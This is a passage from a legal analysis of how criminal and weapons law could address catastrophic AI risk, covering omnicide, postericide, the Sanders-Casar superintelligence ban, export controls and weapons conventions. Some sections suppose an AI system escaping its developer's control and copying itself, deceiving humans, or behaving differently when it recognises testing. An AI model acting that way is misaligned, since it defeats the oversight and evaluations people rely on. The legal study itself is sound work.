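*International Criminal Law and the Future of Humanity* sets out a theory of omnicide as a crime and argues that it is distinct from both genocide and crimes against humanity. The existing definitions support this, since someone who wants to kill everyone does not single out a protected group and may act alone. The paper calls a separate convention urgent because technologies with both civilian and military uses are developing so quickly that many governments and private groups could become able to cause extinction on their own.

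No court could try anyone for completed omnicide, so a convention against it would matter only through related offences such as attempt, conspiracy and incitement, which the 1948 Genocide Convention already punishes in relation to genocide. Many countries already let prosecutors charge people who have agreed on a plan to kill, so an omnicide treaty would help mainly where national law is weak, by obliging governments to criminalise such plans and hand over suspects.

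Proving an intention to destroy humanity could be difficult. A group that wanted to kill as many people as possible might argue that it never expected to kill everyone. The definition of genocide avoids this problem because an intention to destroy a group "in part" is enough. A definition of omnicide could include the same words, but every murderer intends to destroy a part of humanity, so it would also need to set a minimum share of humanity that the perpetrator intended to destroy.

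### Postericide

McKinnon's offence resembles drunk driving, which a driver commits even if he gets home safely. The offence would protect future people as well as those now alive, whereas the European Court of Human Rights has held that states owe human rights obligations only to the living.

Wanting humanity to go extinct would not be enough for a conviction. McKinnon mentions the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, whose supporters hope that humanity will die out as people choose not to have children. They would commit no crime, because their conduct is very unlikely to cause extinction.

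The requirement of systematic conduct reflects a debate about what makes a crime international. The philosopher Larry May's ideal model requires systematic conduct by a state or a similar organisation. Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman think this is not strictly necessary, since failed states can commit international crimes without acting systematically. McKinnon argues that postericide should count as an international crime even under theories that require a collective element. With the requirement, the crime might not cover a lone attacker, and a company could argue that one training run was a single decision and not systematic conduct.

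Critics might also object that everyone imposes some risk on others, for instance by driving. McKinnon replies that danger on this scale is not comparable. In her view, consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and contractualists, who ask which rules people could reasonably accept, both have good grounds to condemn imposing it. She also cites the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's warning that pursuing security can damage other important rights. A loose reading of postericide might do so by making it legally dangerous to work in any field where somebody had predicted the end of the world.

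### Ecocide

Ecocide has come closer to adoption than the other proposals. A working group at the Promise Institute for Human Rights in Los Angeles joined an international expert panel that published a definition in 2021. Under that definition, the accused must know that the act is substantially likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. The act must also be unlawful or "wanton", which the panel defined as reckless disregard for damage clearly excessive in relation to the expected social and economic benefits.

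Lawyers had argued about the fault element for decades. In 1993 Lynn Berat proposed a crime of "geocide", the intentional destruction of species. *The International Crime of Ecocide* (1996) argued that ecocide should require neither intention nor the extinction of a species. The 2021 draft is a compromise, since the accused must know that the damage is likely but need not want it.

The case for a separate crime is much the same as the case for omnicide and postericide. Killean, in *Invited Experts on Ecocide Question*, explains that a new crime frees prosecutors from the requirements of existing crimes, such as an armed conflict or an attack on civilians. Mackintosh (2021), in *200 Words to Save the Planet*, adds that environmental damage in one country can affect people across the globe, which justifies an international crime. The same argument applies to AI, because a system that spreads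 over the internet can also affect people worldwide.

However, replacing "the environment" with "humanity" in the ecocide definition would not be enough, because the panel's definition requires a substantial likelihood of damage no matter how bad the damage would be. A 1% chance of extinction is a terrible risk, but few people would call it a substantial likelihood. McKinnon's phrase "fit to bring about" is more flexible but less precise.

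Vanuatu, Fiji and Samoa formally proposed adding ecocide to the Rome Statute in September 2024. Member states would have to adopt the amendment by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, and it would bind only the members that ratified it. An amendment on postericide would go through the same procedure and would not bind the United States or China, which are not members.

### Mass destruction

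A prosecutor can sometimes add a crime without amending a treaty. David Crane, the first chief prosecutor of the Special Court for Sierra Leone, wants courts to recognise "mass destruction" as a crime against humanity. He developed the idea in response to Russia's attacks on Ukraine and Israel's campaign in Gaza. In an interview with Shinge, *‘When a state decides it can’t win, it begins to punish civilians’*, he describes a party to a conflict that cannot win and so destroys civilian infrastructure purely as punishment. He calls this a general intent crime. The attackers must intend the destruction, but they need not intend to destroy a people, which genocide requires.

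Crane suggests either amending the Rome Statute or charging the conduct as an "other inhumane act", the open-ended last entry in the statute's list of crimes against humanity. As precedent, he cites forced marriage, which appeal judges in Sierra Leone accepted as such an act. Using the existing entry is quick, but prosecutors would still have to prove the other elements of crimes against humanity, including an attack on civilians, so it could not create an endangerment offence. It would also add little to a case against a group that released a pathogen, since murder is already on the list.

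When asked about AI-driven weapons, Crane said that they are tools and that anyone who operates them, directly or indirectly, must still follow the laws of war. His answer covers a general who chooses a target with an AI system's help, but not a system that has escaped everyone's control.

### The American bill to ban superintelligence

Legislators could also ban the technology itself, rather than punish a result or a danger as these proposals would. On 3 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would make it a crime to develop or deploy superintelligence in the United States. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban.

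The definition in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's plan, changed within the month. It at first included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released its Astra model, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI that equals human reasoning. Under the first definition, the plan might have banned Astra immediately.

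The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 September with a higher threshold. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it now covers any system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, as well as any system that can devise and carry out a plan to destroy humanity or take away its power.

The bill reaches much further by also covering systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that the bill lists six of these traits and that a system with any one of them would be banned. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. The first trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’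 ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others include the capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions and to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

The criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. They include up to 20 years in prison in some cases (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). The sponsors' first summary also covered attempts and included a "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means forced dissolution. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, compares the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

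A separate part of the bill would pause work on all systems trained with 10^25 or more computing operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and had made safety rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell such systems.

The bill, S. 5493 in the Senate, has little chance of passing. Cappelletti notes that the Republican majority has struggled to agree even on much milder rules, and the bill will lapse if it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" for the next Congress that would cover only recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it.

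Other bills and laws are milder or have a different aim. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill described in Legisletter's *S. 2938*, would make violators pay at least $1 million a day, but it would not ban superintelligence. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America’s Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would amend the federal criminal code, but its aim is to stop Americans from advancing AI in China. The EU's AI Act relies mainly on fines, which for prohibited practices can be up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

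### Proving that conduct could cause extinction

A criminal court must be sure that the defendant is guilty, but for an endangerment offence it need not be sure that disaster would have followed. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at someone and pulls the trigger. The court can be certain that he created a one-in-six risk of death even if the gun does not fire. Nobody can calculate the odds that an AI system will cause a disaster in this way.

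Published estimates of extinction risk are of limited use in court. McKinnon cites the Stern Review, a 2006 British report on the economics of climate change, which put the chance of human extinction at 0.1% a year, or about 9.5% over a century. The review assumed this figure to decide how much weight to give the distant future. A court could not use it to determine what any one minister or company had contributed to the danger. Surveys of AI researchers have the same weakness, because an expert's estimate for AI in general is not evidence about a particular training run.

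The word "fit" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the conduct really was capable of causing near extinction, or that it appeared capable on the best evidence available at the time. Before the first atomic bomb test, for example, there was an unfounded fear that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody could be guilty of postericide for the test on the first reading, but on the second, anyone who still thought the danger was serious and went ahead might be.

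The second reading suits an endangerment offence better, since people can act only on what they know. But it would allow a court to imprison someone over a danger that never existed. A sensible safeguard would be to require a coherent account of how the disaster could happen, as the German Constitutional Court required of the collider's opponent. A prosecutor in an AI case would have to set out each step from the training run to near extinction and show that the defendants knew of evidence for each one. As with a claim under the right to life, the evidence would be stronger for the early steps than for the later ones.

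A company's own promises might help the prosecution. Sanders' office points out that OpenAI said in 2025 it would "halt further development" if it could not operate its technology safely. If a company published such a limit, crossed it and kept developing the technology, its directors would struggle to claim that they had seen nothing wrong with continuing.

### Whether people could know what is forbidden

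People must be able to work out in advance what a criminal law forbids. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a ban on any AI that could lead to human extinction cannot take effect until after the harm. This is true only if the rule requires extinction to occur. If the rule requires only a risk of extinction, the better objection is that a developer cannot tell whether it bans a new system.

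The same article recommends precise thresholds and strict liability for crossing them. The bill partly follows this advice. A company can count training operations beforehand, so the threshold of 10^25 is easy to obey, although it is a weak indicator of how dangerous a system is. The phrase "most domains or tasks" is much vaguer, because it does not specify which tasks count or whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert.

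Reason objects that today's systems already have some of the precursor traits. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that current models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice an earlier rate, mostly because of the use of AI in research. Lawyers could argue about whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but they would have less to argue about if the models already automate it, as the sponsors believe.

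A law can be broad without being vague, and the sponsors do want to stop the most advanced work for now. But the ban on precursors is permanent, so it would still apply after the pause ended. If every leading model has at least one of the listed traits, the department would then have almost nothing to charter unless developers had learned to remove those traits. Casar probably does not intend this result, since he says he wants AI to produce medical breakthroughs.

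### Whether prison would deter developers

An endangerment offence would make the dangerous training run itself a crime, so a developer could go to prison even if the run succeeded. Without such an offence, a developer who expects either success or extinction has no reason to fear a court.

Campaigners for a crime of ecocide think that company managers are easier to deter than war criminals. Mackintosh et al. (2021) argue that a firm's value depends on its reputation, so managers have a lot to lose from being tried in the same court as war criminals. They also expect managers to start changing their behaviour before any law is in force, once they can see it coming. This is plausible for an oil company that wants to save money on safety. It is less plausible for somebody who believes that a careless rival will build superintelligence unless he builds it first, because he may be willing to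 accept 20 years in prison to prevent that.

But he could not do it alone. Training a leading model takes a large staff and billions of dollars, and the bill would also punish people who fund a banned system. Many engineers and investors would not risk prison for the founder's theory about his rivals. Some employees support the ban, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

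The founder might also argue that he was not reckless, because preventing a greater risk justified the one he took. A court trying him for postericide would have to consider this argument. A flat ban leaves much less room for it, since the legislature has already decided that no private developer may make that choice.

Foreign rivals are a harder problem. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports a new agency and can see a case for a temporary pause, but he opposes a permanent ban by one country (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*). The Sanders-Casar bill would require the government to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the American ban would not wait for them. A developer who feared a Chinese competitor would therefore still have the same motive to build superintelligence, although American law would forbid doing so in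 the United States.

Any offence based on recklessness requires a prosecutor to show what the directors knew. Written warnings are the best proof, so a company's lawyers may advise engineers not to write them. Strict liability would remove this incentive, but it could send people to prison for honest mistakes. A legislature could instead make it a separate offence to train a large model without a documented safety assessment, so that a company with no written warnings could still be prosecuted.

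### The reckless developer

If a company ignores its engineers' warnings that its AI system may escape, and millions of people die, the directors are not guilty of omnicide, because they did not want anyone to die. Crane's crime does not apply either, because there is no armed conflict. Ecocide would apply only if the directors knew that severe environmental damage was substantially likely.

Postericide fits the directors' state of mind much better, but millions of deaths do not prove it because they fall far short of near extinction. The prosecutor would still have to show that the system could have killed almost everyone and that the directors knew of that danger. Engineers who wrote only that the system "may escape" did not necessarily warn of extinction. A well-advised defendant would admit to risking a catastrophe but deny risking anything worse, which would leave the prosecutor with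 manslaughter under national law.

The Sanders and Casar bill would not require proof of any deaths. The directors would have committed the offence during development if the system had a listed trait and they knowingly took the risk that it would have one.

### The risk that does not materialise

Now suppose that the company ignores the same warnings and nothing happens. McKinnon designed postericide for such cases, but the outcome depends on what "fit" means in the definition. If the system must have been capable of causing near extinction, the prosecution fails, because nobody can find out whether it could have escaped. If the test is the evidence available at the time, the prosecution can go ahead, and the absence of harm is no defence for the directors.

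Under the bill, investigators could test whether a model deceives people, hacks into computers or automates research, even if it never tried to escape. These tests are imperfect because a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. But a court could more easily decide whether a model has such an ability than whether it nearly destroyed humanity.

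## Dual-use controls and bans on weapons of mass destruction

The American bill to ban superintelligence would outlaw an AI system because of what it can do. Older laws on dangerous technology rarely take that approach, because most things that help people make weapons also have ordinary uses. A fermentation tank, for example, can grow bacteria for a vaccine or a weapon. Governments usually let companies make such things but control who receives them, and reserve outright bans for the weapons themselves.

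A dual-use item is a good, software or technology with both civilian and military or weapons uses. Much of AI fits this description. Garcia (2026) explains in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* that private technology companies create most military AI, and armed forces then adapt it to their needs.

### How dual-use controls work

The broadest international list of dual-use items comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 42 states use to co-ordinate their exports of conventional arms and related technology. The arrangement dates from 1996 and is not a treaty. Its members choose by consensus what to list, and each decides under its own law which exports to allow. Russia is a member and can block new entries, while China does not take part.

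Regulation 2021/821 makes this list binding EU law, along with others on nuclear, missile, chemical and biological technology. It works in three steps.

1. The EU lists an item, usually by its technical features. Fermenters, for instance, need a capacity of at least 20 litres to count.
2. Anyone who wants to send a listed item out of the EU must first get a licence. The national authority looks at the destination, the buyer and the likely use, and may refuse. Emailing software abroad counts as an export, and so does making it available online to people outside the EU.
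3. A catch-all clause covers unlisted items. If the authority tells an exporter that a buyer may want an item for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, the exporter needs a licence for it, even if it is an ordinary pump. An exporter who already knows of such a use must report it, and the authority then decides whether to require a licence.

The catch-all clause also applies to military uses in countries under an arms embargo. It suits AI better than the list does because it depends on what the buyer intends and what the exporter knows, so nobody has to describe the dangerous model in advance. But a company that never asks what its customers are doing will seldom know enough to trigger the clause, unless the authority finds out first.

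Dual-use controls can even apply to scientific knowledge. In 2011 scientists engineered the bird flu virus H5N1 to spread among ferrets, and Wilson describes the dispute over whether this work was a necessary precaution or would help terrorists. When one of the scientists, Ron Fouchier, wanted to publish his results in an American journal, the Dutch government told him he needed an export licence to send the manuscript. He applied under protest and received one. A Dutch court upheld the government's position in 2013, but an appeal court later set the judgment aside on procedural grounds.

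### American controls on chips and model weights

The United States has used export controls on AI more than any other country. It began in October 2022 by requiring companies to get a licence before selling China the advanced chips needed to train large models.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration extended this into a worldwide system, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few restrictions, most other countries faced quotas, and countries under an American arms embargo could expect to be refused. The rule also introduced the first American licence requirement for model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. The requirement covered the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, ten times the threshold for the pause in the Sanders-Casar bill.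 Weights that a developer had already published were exempt.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it in the meantime, arguing that it burdened companies and damaged relations with friendly countries. The licence requirement for weights therefore never took effect in practice. On the same day, officials reminded companies that American law has its own catch-all clause, which could apply to chips if the seller knew somebody would use them to train models for Chinese weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

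The chip controls had a large gap. A Chinese company that could not legally buy a leading Nvidia processor could still rent time on one abroad, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The chip stayed in Malaysia, for example, and only the results of the computation went to China.

A rule in force since 19 November 2026 addresses this. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the export-control agency in the US Department of Commerce, wants to stop companies from getting round the restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries" (BIS (2026)). The rule's main provisions, according to the law firm client alert Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), are these:

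- A supplier needs a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo. China is one of those countries.
- The rule restores earlier licence requirements for several groups of countries.
- It adds licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because chips sent there might end up elsewhere. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if they qualify, but the exporter must report the sale.

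In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), CyberScoop expects significantly more scrutiny of sales to foreign data centres that rent out their capacity. The Commerce Department calls the products "super intelligence (SI) chips", but the rule applies to advanced AI chips whether or not anyone has used them to build superintelligence. The department's announcement does not mention model weights.

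### What dual-use controls leave out

None of these rules limits what a company may build in its own country. A developer in California can buy American chips and use them to train and run a model there without an export licence, however dangerous the model is. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export, but whether the release needs a licence depends on the employee's nationality, not on how dangerous the project is.

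Governments have an obvious reason to control exports but not domestic training, because export controls mainly hurt rivals, whereas licensing domestic training would hurt their own companies. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2025) observes that governments outside the EU have been wary of new AI laws for fear of losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. The American chip rules, though strict, fit that pattern because they do nothing to make American developers more careful, even if they may slow Chinese developers down.

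Licensing officers also apply the wrong test if the danger is a loss of control, because they check whether the buyer is hostile or likely to pass the item on. A trustworthy buyer in a friendly country would get the licence even if its engineers did not know how to keep the system under control.

General-purpose models are hard to list. A regulator can list a fermenter by its measurable features, but the same model may write poems, correct tax returns and suggest ways to make a virus more infectious. A list could define controlled models by the computing power used to train them, as the 2025 rule did, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. It could instead define them by their dangerous abilities, but somebody has to test for those, and users may discover new ones after the model is on sale.

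Chesterman recalls David Collingridge's 1980 description of this problem. Early on, a government can easily control a technology but knows too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are obvious, control has become difficult and expensive. The catch-all clause reduces the problem when the buyer and purpose are known, but not when a model has millions of anonymous users.

Those users usually receive only the model's answers, so no weights cross a border. An answer might be controlled technology if it contained the specific information needed to produce a listed item, such as a nerve agent precursor. A regulator would then have to treat a single conversation as an export, which is possible in theory but hopeless to enforce without the company's help.

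The largest gap in these controls is for published models. The Wassenaar lists exempt basic scientific research and any technology or software in the public domain. Once a developer has put a model's weights online for anyone to copy, there is nothing left to license, even though every possible attacker can then get the model. The Dutch government's argument in the bird flu case suggests that a state could require a licence before the first upload, but it would first have to add the model to its control list. The American rule of 2025 instead exempted published weights.

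### Bans that depend on purpose

Weapons bans avoid some of these difficulties because they can define a weapon by its purpose. The nearly 190 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce or keep biological agents or toxins, "whatever their origin or method of production", in types and quantities that have no justification for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". They also promise not to make weapons or equipment designed to use such agents for hostile purposes.

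The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 uses a similar test. Any toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity match that purpose. The convention's lists of chemicals mainly determine what companies must declare and what inspectors check. An unlisted new poison is still a chemical weapon if its maker intends to kill people with it.

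The lawyers who drafted these tests wanted to cover future discoveries, and the tests work well for AI. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and his colleagues at an American drug discovery company described reversing the aim of a model that normally helps them avoid toxic compounds. In under six hours it generated about 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be highly toxic. They included the nerve agent VX, which was not in the training data, and many unknown compounds. The team made none of them. If a government had ordered the same search to build a weapon, it could not have defended itself by arguing that a computer designed the molecule or that no chemist had seen it before.

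Wilson's conclusion that AI fits no existing treaty neatly is too pessimistic about AI as a tool for making biological or chemical weapons, because the ban depends on the weapon's purpose, not the technique used to make it. The conclusion fits accidents better. A laboratory that makes a dangerous virus to test a vaccine has a peaceful purpose, so it does not break the ban if the virus escapes.

The purpose test applies to the biological agent, not to the AI model that designed it. A general-purpose model that can help with pathogens is not a biological agent, and its developer can point to many peaceful uses. But a state using a model built solely for a secret weapons programme would already be developing a biological weapon.

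The two conventions also differ in enforcement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to chemical plants. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and a state that suspects another of cheating can only consult it or complain to the UN Security Council. The lack of inspectors matters more as AI reduces the expertise needed for a biological weapon, because the signs of a large programme that spies have traditionally looked for may no longer be there.

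### Resolution 1540 and private groups

The Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention bind states, so a private group cannot breach them directly. The biological convention requires each party to prohibit and prevent biological weapons within its territory, and the chemical convention requires each party to impose criminal penalties. These duties do not apply to states outside the treaties.

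The Security Council closed this gap in 2004 with resolution 1540. It acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, so the resolution binds every UN member. The resolution imposes three kinds of duty.

States must not support any non-state actor that tries to obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using these weapons. The laws must also cover attempting these acts, taking part as an accomplice, and assisting or financing them. States must also control "related materials" by accounting for them, securing them, policing national borders and licensing exports.

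Resolution 1540 is wider than ordinary export law because states must secure related materials at home as well as control their export. It defines related materials as materials, equipment and technology that could help somebody design or produce the weapons and that are covered by a relevant treaty or arrangement or by a state's own control list. A government that listed models with dangerous biological abilities could therefore argue that it had to protect their weights from theft, even if the developer never exported them. Until a treaty, arrangement or national list includes such models, the resolution probably doesn't require this.

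UN Security Council Resolution 1540 covers only nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. It would not cover an AI system that could shut down every power station on a continent. A committee of the Council reviews states' reports, but it cannot punish a state that has done nothing to implement the resolution.

### Whether AI could be a weapon of mass destruction

Unlike resolution 1540, the UN's general definition of weapons of mass destruction can cover new technologies. In August 1948 the Commission for Conventional Armaments, a body under the Security Council, defined these weapons as atomic explosive weapons, radioactive material weapons, lethal chemical and biological weapons, and "any weapons developed in the future which have characteristics comparable in destructive effect".

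The best argument for including AI is that these words refer to a weapon's effect, not its physics or chemistry. A system built by a government to wreck other countries' power grids, water supplies and hospitals at once could kill as many people as an atomic bomb without an explosion. Swarms of armed drones are a more familiar example. Zachary Kallenborn, an American analyst, argued in 2020 that some could be weapons of mass destruction because they could do great harm and could not reliably tell civilians from soldiers.

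The main argument against counting AI as a weapon of mass destruction is that the definition covers only weapons. Lawyers generally use that word for things people design or use to injure others or destroy property. A nuclear reactor can kill thousands of people if it melts down, but nobody calls it a weapon, and a commercial chatbot is more like the reactor. The definition also refers to a weapon's *characteristics*, which suggests that it covers types of weapon rather than ordinary objects that someone uses as weapons, as the September 11 hijackers used airliners. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would be even harder to include, because no person would be using it against anyone.

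Another difficulty is the comparison with the atomic bomb's destructive effect. In the deliberate attack, where a group makes a pathogen with an AI system's help, the destructive effect comes from the pathogen, which is already on the list as a biological weapon. Adding the AI system would be a little like listing a chemistry textbook alongside chemical weapons. A gradual transfer of decisions to machines would not qualify either, because it might destroy nothing.

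On balance, the definition could cover an AI system built to cause mass destruction, but not a general-purpose model or a company's failed product. Classification would also have limited legal effect. The 1948 commission defined the term to settle which weapons fell outside its remit, since a separate UN body was dealing with atomic energy, and it did not ban anything. No treaty prohibits weapons of mass destruction as a class. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to put them in orbit, and a 1971 treaty bans them from the deep seabed, but a state could still build an AI weapon on land.

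Even weapons named in the definition of weapons of mass destruction have not always been banned. The definition has included radioactive material weapons, which spread radiation without a nuclear explosion, from the beginning. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly proposed a treaty against them in 1979, but governments never concluded one.

The UN General Assembly has discussed new types of weapons of mass destruction every few years since 1975, when the Soviet Union proposed a general treaty against them. Western governments objected that they could not ban weapons nobody had identified, or verify compliance with such a ban, and wanted a separate agreement for each new weapon as it appeared. Later resolutions largely follow the Western approach. The Assembly reaffirms that states should prevent new types from emerging, and asks the Conference on Disarmament, the UN's negotiating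 forum in Geneva, to keep the matter under review and recommend negotiations on specific types when necessary.

The resolutions therefore add a procedure but no prohibition, and General Assembly resolutions are not binding. Any state that thought an AI weapon was close could ask the Conference to take it up. But the Conference has 65 members, decides by consensus, and has not produced a treaty since the nuclear test ban of 1996.

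### The talks on autonomous weapons

Diplomats have made more progress on the narrower subject of autonomous weapons, which identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a framework treaty with 128 parties to which states add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. In 1995 states used it to ban blinding laser weapons before any army had deployed them, so the treaty can deal with a new technology in advance.

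A group of government experts worked for three years under a mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (CCW, 2025). Its chair told delegates at a UN meeting that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026.

The parties then met in Geneva in November 2026 and gave the experts two more years to turn those elements into an instrument, but no mandate to negotiate a treaty. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a detailed Japanese account of the conference, notes that the word "negotiate" is missing from the decision. The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and their 2028 report must recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol.

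The proposals before the conference were far apart:

| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Committee chair | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Text of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

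The United States argued that states could update a non-binding text easily and apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, could reduce the danger to civilians. Russia contended that existing humanitarian law governs autonomous weapons, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Most other governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind.

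The conference works by consensus, so the majority could not prevail. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries had voted three weeks earlier, in a General Assembly committee, for a resolution calling for negotiations on the subject. Only five states voted against it, but they included the United States and Russia, and China abstained. The Swiss government called the Geneva outcome a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the failure to agree on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate (ICRC, 2026).

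Even a binding protocol would probably not address most of the risks from advanced AI. The experts have to explain how international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons. Their September report focuses on commanders and operations, recommending, for example, that armies limit the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack, and keep the ability to switch a weapon off where feasible. Such limits don't apply to a company that trains a model in peacetime, because it isn't conducting a military operation.

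Humanitarian law has one important rule for peacetime. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use. A defence ministry might therefore have to examine an AI weapon before deploying it, but this rule too applies only to weapons, and the United States is not a party to the protocol.

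The Red Cross has proposed a ban that comes closer to addressing the problem of control. It would cover autonomous weapons whose behaviour nobody can predict, along with those that target people. 日本時事新聞 reports that the idea had wide support among the experts but did not get into their final text. After the conference, the Red Cross repeated the proposal, citing evidence that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users. Such a ban would cover only armed systems, but it would establish that unpredictability alone can make a technology unacceptable, even if its owner means well.

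The other diplomatic efforts also concern military use. Garcia describes a series of summits on responsible military AI and a political declaration endorsed by more than 50 states, none of it binding. She considers the use of AI in nuclear command systems the most serious long-term danger, because it could cause false alarms and leave leaders too little time to think. This could plausibly lead to catastrophic harm, but the Geneva talks are about weapons that choose their own targets, so they don't cover a system that only advises a president.

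### The deliberate attack

Weapons law fits this case better than any category discussed so far. The group makes a pathogen to kill people, so the pathogen has no peaceful justification. The fact that an AI system supplied the missing knowledge doesn't change this. Resolution 1540 requires every UN member to make the group's conduct a crime.

A national prosecution would be much simpler than a trial for crimes against humanity. In Britain, for example, the Biological Weapons Act 1974 copies the purpose test from the Biological Weapons Convention and allows life imprisonment. One person working alone can commit the offence by developing or acquiring the agent, so the police can arrest him before he tries to use it.

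Enforcing these bans is harder than defining them. Wilson reported in 2013 that anybody could order a custom genome online for a few thousand dollars. Neither the convention nor the resolution specifies that companies selling DNA must check their orders, or that AI developers must watch for users who ask about pathogens. Each state decides what its laws and controls contain, and a group that wants such a weapon will look for a country with weak rules.

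Dual-use controls add some protection if the group has to import equipment, because a supplier who learned of the plan would have to report it even if the equipment was too small to be on the control list. The controls would not help if the group, the laboratory and the AI company were all in the same country.

### The reckless developer

Suppose a company trains an AI system despite written warnings that it may escape, and millions of people die. The company made no weapon and had no hostile purpose, because it only wanted to sell a product. The biological and chemical weapons conventions both allow peaceful work, however dangerous. A prosecutor could not rely on the 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction either, because it creates no offence.

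If the escaped system killed people with a pathogen, the pathogen would have no peaceful justification. But the directors did not develop it to kill people, or know that anyone would. A victim state might argue that the company's home government had failed in its duty under the Biological Weapons Convention to prevent the development of such agents on its territory. This argument is untested, and it would not apply if the system had cut off food or electricity instead.

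The company probably would not have needed an export licence. If it is American and trained the system at home, it transferred nothing. If it trained the system at its own data centre in Malaysia, it might qualify for the November 2026 rule's exemption for buyers with American headquarters. Even a control on model weights would only have required the company to ask permission before sending them to a chosen recipient, but an escaping system would copy itself to computers nobody had chosen.

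Export licensing is still a useful model because an exporter of a listed item has to apply before exporting it, and an official can refuse because of a risk, without proof that harm will follow. To cover reckless AI developers, a new law would have to require a licence for training instead of export, and have officials assess whether the company can control the system as well as who will receive it. Applying this across borders would require a treaty with agreed limits on training.

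## Self-defence, necessity and the Security Council

Until such a treaty exists, a government that fears an AI project in another country has to rely on the general law of war and peace. Future of Citizenship's *Pacta sunt servanda...ab AI?* (October 2026), a post on a blog about AI and citizenship law, considers whether the law of war and peace allows force against rogue AI. Strategists already discuss attacks on rival countries' data centres.

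After the Second World War, the UN Charter took the right to use force away from individual states and gave it to the Security Council (The National, 2026). As a general rule, Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against another country's territory or independence. But Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace.

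### Whether training a model is an armed attack

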